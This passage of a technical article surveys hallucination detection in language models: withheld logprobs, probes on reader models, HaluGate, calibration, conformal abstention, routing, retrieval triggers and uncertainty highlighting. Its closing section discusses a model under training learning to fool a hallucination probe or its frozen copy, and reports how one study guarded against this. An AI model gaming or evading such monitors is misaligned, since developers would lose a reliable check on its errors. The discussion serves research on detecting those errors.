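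The explanation that best fits the timing is that OpenAI withholds logprobs to hide its models' reasoning, since it began refusing to return them with its first reasoning model. When OpenAI introduced that model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for not showing the raw reasoning. Returning logprobs for the reasoning would reveal it, because each logprob comes with its token.

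A provider could return logprobs for the visible answer only, but after a long chain of reasoning the answer's probability is often close to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. A provider might reasonably decide that returning such easily misread values would do more harm than good, though no provider appears to have said so publicly.

Maintenance work may be another reason to withhold logprobs. A provider has to keep them working on every model, alongside features such as speculative decoding that can interfere with them. The errors on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 look more like poor maintenance than policy, since OpenAI's servers accepted some requests for logprobs and failed on others. A company might prefer to drop the feature if few customers used it, but this is also a guess, because neither company has published how many do.

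Providers have one more reason to withhold logprobs if they sell a separate endpoint that does the same job. Dong suggested confident classification as one of the main uses for logprobs, and OpenAI's Decisions API does almost exactly that. OpenAI can charge for that endpoint and train it for the task without showing customers the probabilities behind ordinary text. There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld logprobs for this reason, and it began refusing to return them two years before the endpoint existed.

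### Would one coarse score be a good compromise?

A provider could run a probe on its own model's hidden states and return only a rating with each answer, such as low, medium or high risk of error. A linear probe would add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model.

The rating would also reveal very little. A three-level rating carries at most 1.6 bits, while the top 20 logprobs for a 500-token answer take up 80,000 bytes. Nobody could use a rating to recover W or learn what the model had considered in its hidden reasoning. Rating each of 14 details separately would be far more useful to a reader than rating the whole answer once, and would still reveal only about 22 bits.

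Since June 2026, developers have been able to ask OpenAI to return moderation scores for the input and output in the same response as the generated text. These scores measure harmful content, not hallucination, and come from a moderation model rather than a probe. Still, they show that a provider can return its own assessment of an answer without revealing how the model produced it.

Competitors could still use a rating to distill the model, by discarding every answer with a high risk of error and training on the rest. This would give them cleaner data than they have now. Rate limits and contract terms would restrain this only as well as they restrain distillation in general.

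For an honest developer, the main drawback is that the provider has to set the levels without knowing the application. If two answers have error probabilities of 0.31 and 0.59 and the provider labels both "medium", a medical service that wants to withhold anything above 0.4 can't tell them apart. Ten levels would help, but they would reveal up to 3.3 bits per answer. Developers would also have to measure how often answers at each level are wrong on their own questions, because probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The same level could mean 10% errors in one application and 40% in another.

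A "low risk" label on a false answer could do more harm than no label. Probes are weakest on errors that a model repeats with confidence, such as popular myths, and users might take the label as the provider's assurance that the answer is true. This would probably concern the provider's lawyers. Returning only warnings would be safer, along with a clear statement that the absence of a warning is not evidence that an answer is true, although many users would ignore that statement.

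The technical case for such a score seems good. It avoids most of the leakage that might justify withholding logprobs, and it uses hidden states, which usually contain more evidence of error than token probabilities do. The provider would have to retrain and retest the probe for each new version of the model, and publish error rates for each level so that customers could tell when the meaning of "high risk" had changed. Labelling new answers for each update would cost a company of this size very little. Publishing the error rates would be harder, since they would also show how often the model itself is wrong.

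## What can a developer do when the model's internals are closed?

A developer without access to a hosted model's internals can run an open-weight model over the returned text and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. When there is a source document, the probe is fairly good at detecting statements the document doesn't support. Detectors that use only the text are also fairly good at this, and one of them did better than the probe on unfamiliar data. Without a source document, the probe's accuracy depends heavily on which facts the open model has learned.

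### How a reader model works

1. The developer joins the source, the question and the finished answer into one text.
2. A small open-weight model, the reader, processes this text in a single forward pass and writes nothing.
3. The software saves the reader's hidden states or attention weights.
4. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns them into a probability of error.

Running a small reader model over the source and answer takes little computation. A reader with 0.5 billion parameters uses about 1 billion operations per token, or 2.2 trillion for a 2,000-token source and a 200-token answer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 308 trillion to process the same text, so the reader adds less than 1% to that work. A 9-billion-parameter reader would add 13%.

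As with the Decisions API, the developer can't see how uncertain the model was when it wrote the answer. This matters little when a summary adds a notice period that isn't in the contract, because the reader model has the contract too. But if the hosted model gives a birthday from memory, the reader model can check the date only if it has learned the correct one. The method should therefore be better at detecting unfaithful answers than factual errors.

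### Contradictions in news and stories

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version, which they call an observer model. They fitted a logistic regression to the reader's hidden state at the answer's last full stop. Their main readers were Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The probe's F1 scores were 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. The attention-based Lookback Lens, applied to the same kind of reader, scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower. A harder test used 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years and then goes to the barber for a haircut. On this test, the probe scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter reader and 0.84 with the largest. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

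The news scores are probably too high. An OpenAI model wrote the false sentences under instructions to add a detail that the article didn't support. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up traces of that process.

The probe may also respond partly to repetition. When the researchers ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages repeated themselves, often word for word. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of a model writing summaries. A strong push towards "hallucinated" raised the hallucination rate to 86%, while a strong push the other way lowered it to 35% but raised the repetition rate to 84%. The probe might therefore give a faithful paraphrase a higher hallucination score than a copied sentence.

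### Seven readers on natural errors

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested readers on RAGTruth, a data set whose errors arose naturally. They computed 18 kinds of signal from each reader, including its attention to the source, the size of its hidden states and how early its next-token prediction stabilized. They trained one combination of classifiers on these signals from 72,135 examples across five data sets, and another on RAGTruth alone.

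The table gives each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth. The last column shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection held out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | RAGTruth | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 0.678 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 0.678 |
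| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.686 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (text only) | – | 0.750 |

The reader's size made little difference. On the unseen collection, every reader did worse than MiniCheck-FT5, a model trained to compare claims with documents. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to training the readers on sources cut to 1,200 characters, while the unseen sources averaged about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer sources to shrink the gap to between one and three points, but they haven't shown this.

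All seven readers beat the published scores of about 0.73 and 0.75 for ReDeEP, which uses the internals of the model that wrote the answer. This doesn't show that a reader works better than access to those internals. The readers' RAGTruth version was trained on 10,563 labelled answers from that data set and tested on a mix of answers from six models. Some of those models hallucinated far more often than others, so a detector could gain accuracy just by recognising the style of a model that hallucinates often.

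Separate scores for each writer would help to rule this out. The paper reports such scores, including 0.85 for GPT-4, but its processed data no longer recorded who wrote each answer. The researchers instead divided the answers into artificial groups of 377, so the 0.85 isn't evidence about GPT-4.

It is also unclear how much the reader's internals contribute. One of the 18 signals is the score from HHEM, a separate text-only detector. Attention signals account for over 88% of one classifier's total feature importance, but they also make up about 95% of the inputs for Qwen2.5 7B. Collecting them requires the reader's full attention weights, which fast attention implementations don't store.

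*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost when a detector built on one model is applied to another model's answers. The researchers computed ReDeEP's two scores inside Qwen3 0.6B and trained a classifier on that model's answers about financial reports. The classifier's F1 was 0.75 on both Qwen's own answers and those from GPT-4.1 mini. On the GPT-4.1 mini answers, GPT-5 scored 0.77 as a judge, while Qwen3 0.6B scored only 0.45 when asked for a verdict in words. The classifier caught 94% of the bad answers, but 37% of its warnings were false.

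These results fit the expectation that a reader loses little when it has the source. But they are not a clean test, because the two sets of answers contained different errors and the labels came from LettuceDetect, a text-only detector, with confirmation from other language models.

### Factual errors without a source

The observer and proxy-analyzer studies tested only whether a source supports an answer. Other experiments suggest that a reader model can also detect some factual errors. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes, for example, usually worked nearly as well on another model's answers as on those of the model they were trained on.

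In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full sets of questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well.

The reason may be that models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions were hard for both. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On these questions, probes that used a model's own hidden states did better than probes that used the other model's for facts, but not for mathematics.

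The advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA for the three smaller models, averaged over layers, in a comparison that included a 32-billion-parameter reader. The published figures imply that even a model's own probe scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. However, the probes read only the question. The signal is usually stronger at the answer, and this experiment doesn't measure how much of that signal a reader would miss.

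Using a strong second model to judge the answers can more than make up for having no access to the first model's internals. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether answers to general-knowledge questions were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did.

A second model's token probabilities can help estimate a closed model's confidence, even if the second model is weaker. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tested this on GPT-4's answers in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They measured average accuracy as a system answers a growing share of questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Random ordering would score about 73%. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, and combining that confidence with the second model's probabilities raised the score to 84.6%.

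So the expected weakness on factual errors is real but smaller than the birthday example suggests, at least when the two models have learned similar facts. Pairing a small reader with a leading commercial model is harder, because the reader has learned fewer facts and could flag correct statements as errors.

### HaluGate

HaluGate checks an answer without any signals from the model that wrote it. It belongs to vLLM Semantic Router, a program that sits between users and models and chooses a model for each request. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, published in December 2025, explains its three stages:

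1. The Sentinel decides whether the prompt asks for facts. "When was Einstein born?" does, while "Write a poem about autumn" does not.
2. The Detector reads the source, the question and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported.
3. The Explainer compares each flagged passage with the source. It reports a contradiction or a lack of support, and drops the flag if the source supports the passage after all.

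The source can be a retrieved document or the output of a tool the model called. In vLLM's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate flags both figures as contradictions.

The full check runs without a GPU and takes 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile. Long sources take longer; the Detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. The Explainer adds about 18 milliseconds for each flagged passage.

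The Sentinel takes only 12 milliseconds and lets the system skip many checks. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) reports that 40% to 60% of queries don't ask for facts, and gives this formula:

average cost = Sentinel + share of factual queries × (Detector + flagged passages × Explainer)

If half the queries are factual and each answer has two flagged passages, the median times give 12 + 0.5 × (45 + 2 × 18), or about 53 milliseconds per query. Checking every answer without the Sentinel would take 81 milliseconds per query.

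HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. On its own, the Detector misses nearly half of unsupported tokens, and about a third of its flags are wrong, giving it an F1 of 0.59. The Explainer can remove false flags, but it doesn't check passages the Detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole system.

Without a source, HaluGate can only mark a factual answer as unverified. This limit is sensible because LettuceDetect, on which vLLM modelled the Detector, did worse than guessing when it had no document. According to the vLLM Semantic Router documentation page *Hallucination Detection*, the feature is off by default, and developers turn it on for chosen types of request. vLLM calls contradictions of a source "extrinsic" hallucinations, while O'Neill and colleagues call them "intrinsic".

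HaluGate and a reader model both run a transformer over the source and the answer, then classify its hidden states. The main difference is that vLLM trained HaluGate's transformer for the task, whereas a reader stays unchanged and only the classifier is trained. For a developer with source documents, a purpose-trained checker is the better starting point, given MiniCheck's lead on unseen data. A reader is more useful for factual errors, which HaluGate doesn't check for.

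### What each level of access allows

Developers without access to a model's internals may lose less than the best probes' scores suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined everything available outside the model: the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence. They then measured how much hidden states added for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

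On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, using hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the comparison also included the full text of the response. When the models had to recall catalogue numbers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was at most 0.004. This result is weak evidence about other tasks, because the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. The comparison also assumes access to token probabilities.

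If an API returns token probabilities, they can help detect hallucinations when repeated samples all agree. One detector in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses semantic entropy when the sampled answers differ in meaning. When they all mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, so the detector switches to a classifier that uses the answers' token probabilities.

| Method | Text only | Text and logprobs | Full internals |
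|---|---|---|---|
| HaluGate or another source checker | yes, with a source | yes, with a source | yes, with a source |
| Probe on a reader model | yes | yes | yes |
| Stated confidence | yes | yes | yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy | yes | yes | yes |
| Perplexity, lowest token probability | no | yes | yes |
| Entropy, claim-conditioned probability | no | if the API returns alternatives | yes |
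| Lookback Lens, ReDeEP and RAUQ on the writer | no | no | yes |
| Probe on the writer's hidden states | no | no | yes |

GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 models return no logprobs, so their users can use only the methods in the first four rows. All four can run on text that an application has already stored, although repeated sampling also requires new calls to the same model.

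## How can an application act on an uncertainty score?

An application can respond to a high uncertainty score by withholding the answer, sending the question to a stronger model, looking up a document or passing the case to a person. Each response has drawbacks and is unnecessary when the original answer was right. A developer therefore needs to know how likely an error is at a given score, how much harm errors do, and how much time and money checks take.

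### Turning a score into a probability

Raw scores are rarely well calibrated, but a developer can correct them with labelled answers from the application. Two common methods start from the log-odds of the raw score s, z = ln(s / (1 − s)):

temperature scaling: P(error) = σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: P(error) = σ(a × z + b)

The fitted values of T, or of a and b, minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.10 becomes 0.25. For a score that isn't limited to the range 0 to 1, such as semantic entropy, Platt scaling can use the score in place of z.

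Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct scores that are consistently too high. Scores are likely to be too high when a probe's training data contained as many wrong answers as right ones. If the live model is wrong only 5% of the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. Platt scaling can correct for this with a = 1 and b = −ln 19, or about −2.94, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.32. Neither method changes the ranking of the answers, as long as a is positive.

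Fifty labels may be enough to calibrate a score if errors are common. When Islam tested Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, a temperature fitted on 50 messages cut the median calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and one fitted on 400 messages cut it to 0.058. But Jev got about a fifth of those messages wrong, so 50 labels included about ten errors. At an error rate of 5%, they would include two or three, which is too few to fit Platt's two constants reliably.

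A correction fitted on one task may be wrong for another. Jev was overconfident on the banking messages, but Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das in which it was underconfident on police reports of car crashes.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a check always finds and fixes an error. Returning an answer unchecked then has an expected cost of P(error) × cost of an error, so a check is worthwhile when:

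P(error) > cost of a check / cost of an error

If a check costs $2 and an undetected error costs $40, the application should check every answer with an error probability above 5%.

A developer with calibrated probabilities can set this threshold from the costs alone, as the ICLR Blogposts article *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains. Without calibration, the developer needs labelled data to set it. In one of the article's examples, a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its predictions and 70% to the rest, but the true accuracies are 80% and 20%. A developer who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted these figures would accept every prediction, since the confidences average 80%, but only 50% would be correct. Labelled data would show that accepting only the 90% group meets the target.

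Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 1.2% among the 865 answers that the detector doesn't flag, compared with 5% among all 1,000. But 95 of the 135 flagged answers are correct, so an application that withheld every flagged answer would lose more than two correct answers for every wrong one.

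Checking only the flagged answers costs $270, and the ten missed errors cost $400, so the total is $670. Checking every answer would cost $2,000, as would returning them all unchecked. The detector is worth using here because errors are expensive. If an undetected error cost less than $6.75, the 135 checks would cost more than the 40 errors they prevent.

The 80% detection rate is uncertain. If the developer had labelled only these 1,000 answers, the estimate would be based on 50 errors and have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

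### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of answers that an application returns, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, withholding the flagged answers gives 86.5% coverage and 1.2% risk. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. To draw one, a developer sorts labelled answers from least to most uncertain, then adds them one at a time and recalculates the error rate. A detector with no signal gives a flat line at the model's overall error rate.

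Bhatnagar and colleagues report such a curve for their hidden-state detector, tested on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to trivia questions. In this test, the detector read only the question. Accuracy was 85.7% with every answer returned, 91.6% at 80% coverage, 95.6% at 60% and 97.7% at 40%.

These figures conflict with the paper's table of labels, in which the model answered only 56.7% of the trivia questions correctly. At that rate, even a perfect detector could reach at most 71% accuracy at 80% coverage (0.567 / 0.8). The curve may instead show how often the detector's verdicts were right. Either way, a developer can't use it to determine how accurate the returned answers would be.

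### What conformal abstention guarantees

A threshold can look safe on a small labelled set by luck. In Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the correction for this is simple. The application declines to answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

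(wrong answers returned + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled questions and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 5%, the chosen threshold can let through at most four wrong answers. With ten, the left side is at least 1/11, or about 9%, so the application would have to decline every question. A 5% target needs at least 19 labelled questions.

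Adding the extra 1 counts the next, unseen question as one the model gets wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to take any position among them, and the chance of returning a wrong answer to it is at most α.

This argument requires the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This is true if the questions are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change. A new kind of customer or a model update can break this condition, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

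The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the application declines. If the application declines 80 of 100 questions and gets 5 of the other 20 wrong, it meets a 5% target even though a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible labelled sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target.

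Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro. Their main confidence score was the number of extra answers, out of ten sampled, that the model judged to match its original one. On reasoning questions about people's schedules, with a 10% target and 3,200 labelled questions, the system using this score declined 11.2% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With the log-probability of the answer as the score, it declined 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. Some of the schedule answers were long, which makes the probability of a whole answer less informative. The two scores did about equally well on trivia, where answers were short.

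The measured error rates depend on automatic labels. For the schedule questions, Gemini itself judged whether an answer matched the reference. After checking 100 cases by hand, the researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher, so a measured rate of 6.5% could be as much as 11.5%.

They also tested stricter rules designed to meet the target with 95% probability. With ten labelled questions and a 10% error target, no threshold can qualify under one of these rules, yet the reported error rate is about 12%. The software probably answered every question when no threshold qualified. A live application should instead decline to answer until it has enough labelled questions.

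### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

An application can send flagged questions to a stronger model instead of declining to answer them. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the stronger model corrects 24 of the 40 wrong answers that the detector flagged, but gives wrong answers to 2 of the 95 flagged questions that the small model got right. Errors fall from 50 to 28: the 10 that the detector missed, 16 that the stronger model also gets wrong, and 2 new ones. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per question, the average cost rises to 2.35 times that of the small model alone, compared with 10 times for using the stronger model throughout.

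The saving depends mostly on how many questions the detector flags. If it flagged 50% of them, the average cost would be 6 times that of the small model, and much of the saving would be lost.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose their detector for routing because it can score a question before the model answers. They say routing improves correctness, but they measured only the detector, not a complete system with a second model. Waiting for part of the answer helps a little. On MMLU-Pro, where answers are long, the detector's AUROC rose by 4.9 percentage points between the first 5% of the answer's tokens and the last. A service could route the clearest cases at once and reconsider the others later, although by then the user may have started reading the answer.

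The best-measured routing systems, such as Google's for cyberattack prompts, screen for misuse. They are good evidence that routing can save money, but factual questions are harder to route because the second model may not know the answer either.

### Fetching documents when uncertainty rises

If the model lacks a fact, a search may help more than a second model. Many applications search once, before the model starts to answer, but a long answer may later need facts that the question didn't mention. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), uses token probabilities to decide when to search again:

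1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token's probability is above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. If not, the draft becomes a search query, without its low-probability words.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

If the draft is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "Sydney" has a probability of 0.26, the query becomes "The capital of Australia is". Leaving out the doubtful word keeps a wrong guess from affecting the search.

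Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. The model matched the reference answer on 28% of questions without retrieval, 39% with a single search at the start, and 51% with FLARE. The gain of 12 percentage points over a single search is an upper estimate of what the uncertainty trigger contributes, because some of that gain comes from searching more than once.

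A low probability may only reflect a choice of words, in which case the search is wasted. *DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by asking whether later text relies on the doubtful token:

trigger score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × (0 for words such as "the", otherwise 1)

DRAGIN also uses attention to choose the words of the query. With Llama 2 models, it scored higher than FLARE on multi-step questions. But it needs attention weights, whereas FLARE needs only logprobs, so FLARE can run on some hosted APIs.

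A simple uncertainty score may be enough to decide when to retrieve information. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of making this decision. Simple uncertainty scores often led to about as many right answers as more complex systems, with less computation.

None of these triggers will fire when a model writes a popular myth with high probability. An application whose users often ask about subjects with popular myths would do better to search every time.

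### Passing cases to a person

Islam's test also measured how much human work a score could save. Jev sorted 79.5% of the banking messages into the correct category out of 77. With a score threshold chosen so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions were right, 58% to 60% of messages could be sorted without a person. For 1,000 messages, the application would sort about 590 automatically, with up to 30 errors, and send the other 410 to a person. Sorting all 1,000 automatically would produce about 205 errors.

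Reviewers should be able to search the full list of categories, not just the model's top suggestions. In 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, so neither taking its second choice nor recalibrating its probabilities could recover it.

This test measured classification, where a reviewer can read the message and decide quickly. Checking a factual claim may take several minutes of searching, and with a detector like the one in the worked example, about 70% of those searches would confirm that the answer was right. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to approve flagged answers without looking closely.

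### Marking doubtful words for readers

An application can also show readers the uncertainty and let them decide what to check. People easily miss errors when uncertain text isn't marked. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. On a comparison that the language model tended to get wrong, 47% of people using it chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine.

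In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers coloured measurements in GPT-3's answers red if their token had a probability of 50% or less. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without highlights, 53% with red highlights, and 58% when the other numbers were also coloured green. The highlights helped by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not.

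But Spatharioti and colleagues had chosen tasks in which wrong numbers usually had low probabilities and right ones had high probabilities. The experiment shows that people respond to accurate highlights, but not that token probabilities would produce accurate highlights in normal use. A green highlight on a wrong number with a high probability could do more harm than no highlight.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that highlighting the least probable tokens did not help programmers correct code. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes per piece. One piece had no highlights, one had the least probable tokens highlighted, and one had the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of code.

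| | No highlights | Low token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Reached the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on predicted edits than with highlights based on token probabilities, but the difference in speed between predicted-edit highlights and no highlights was less certain. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

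The low-probability tokens were often the names of new variables or the start of a statement, where several choices would work equally well. The same problem arises with "doctor" and "physician" in ordinary text. Spatharioti and colleagues avoided much of it by highlighting only measurements, which usually have one right value. A developer who has only token probabilities should probably do something similar and mark only the names, dates and numbers that have low probability.

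The result for predicted edits is optimistic because the highlights were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other people correct the same code beforehand, with six working on each piece, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. A real product would have to predict edits to new code. The highlights may also have discouraged people from looking elsewhere. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass the tests but left another bug. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted code with the remaining bug, though so did a few people in the other groups.

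Accurate highlights are also less useful than one might expect for people who already know the work. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional translators correct machine translations with several kinds of highlighting, including one based on the translation model's uncertainty. Highlights made by people worked only slightly better than automatic ones. The effect of highlights depended more on the kind of text, the language and the editor's speed than on how the highlights were made, so a more accurate detector might not have helped these translators much.

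A confidence rating for a whole answer has only a small effect on how accurate people think the answer is. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers came with a high or low confidence rating, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so a misleading confidence rating could cancel out whatever people had noticed for themselves.

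Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But their trust fell further when the answer had carried a high confidence rating, so Warren and colleagues suggest that developers prefer cautious ratings. They also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more right ones.

Readers may not know what a confidence rating means. In eight interviews, people variously took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how well the answer matched the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had double-checked the answer. A plain statement such as "about one in five answers with this mark is wrong" would be clearer, provided the developer has measured that rate.

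People's preferences are a poor guide to which design helps them find errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people's favourite design coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and it increased their trust in the model. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand. If a real detector got many of the colours wrong, that added trust would be harmful.

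For long answers, readers may need help deciding what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains the concern about each one and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people who had limited time, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than confidence marks alone did. The sample is small, but the result fits a complaint from programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study that they often couldn't tell what to change in response to a highlight.

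### Training a model against its detector

A developer who controls the model can also use a detector during training, so that the model makes fewer errors in the first place. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with the system that asks Gemma 3 12B to keep, retract or correct doubtful details. One probe scores each retraction, and another scores each correction. The reward is:

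reward = probe score × clarity × relevance

The original Gemma model scores each response for clarity and relevance, so the model in training can't get a high reward for nonsense that the probe rates favorably. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

Scoring responses with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing time. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same responses with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

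Rewarding a low hallucination score during training is risky because a low score does not guarantee a true answer. If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, training can change those states so that the probe gives false statements low scores. This would be worse than not training at all, because the text would be as wrong as before and the developer could no longer use the probe to detect the errors.

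Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy reads the text written by the model being trained, so changes to that model's hidden states can't affect the reward unless they also change the text. They also used separate probes to find hallucinations, and never rewarded the model for lowering those probes' scores.

The trained model could still learn phrasings that mislead the frozen copy, or avoid errors by saying less, so the researchers checked for both. Without inserted corrections, it made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Results on standard tests barely changed, apart from a drop of two percentage points on MMLU. The reward probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections when they read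 the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not distorted the signal.

These checks are encouraging, but the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer. Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so an evasion that also misled Gemini could have gone largely unnoticed. Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from running the probes while the model answered, so a developer who trains a model this way still needs a detector that works after training.
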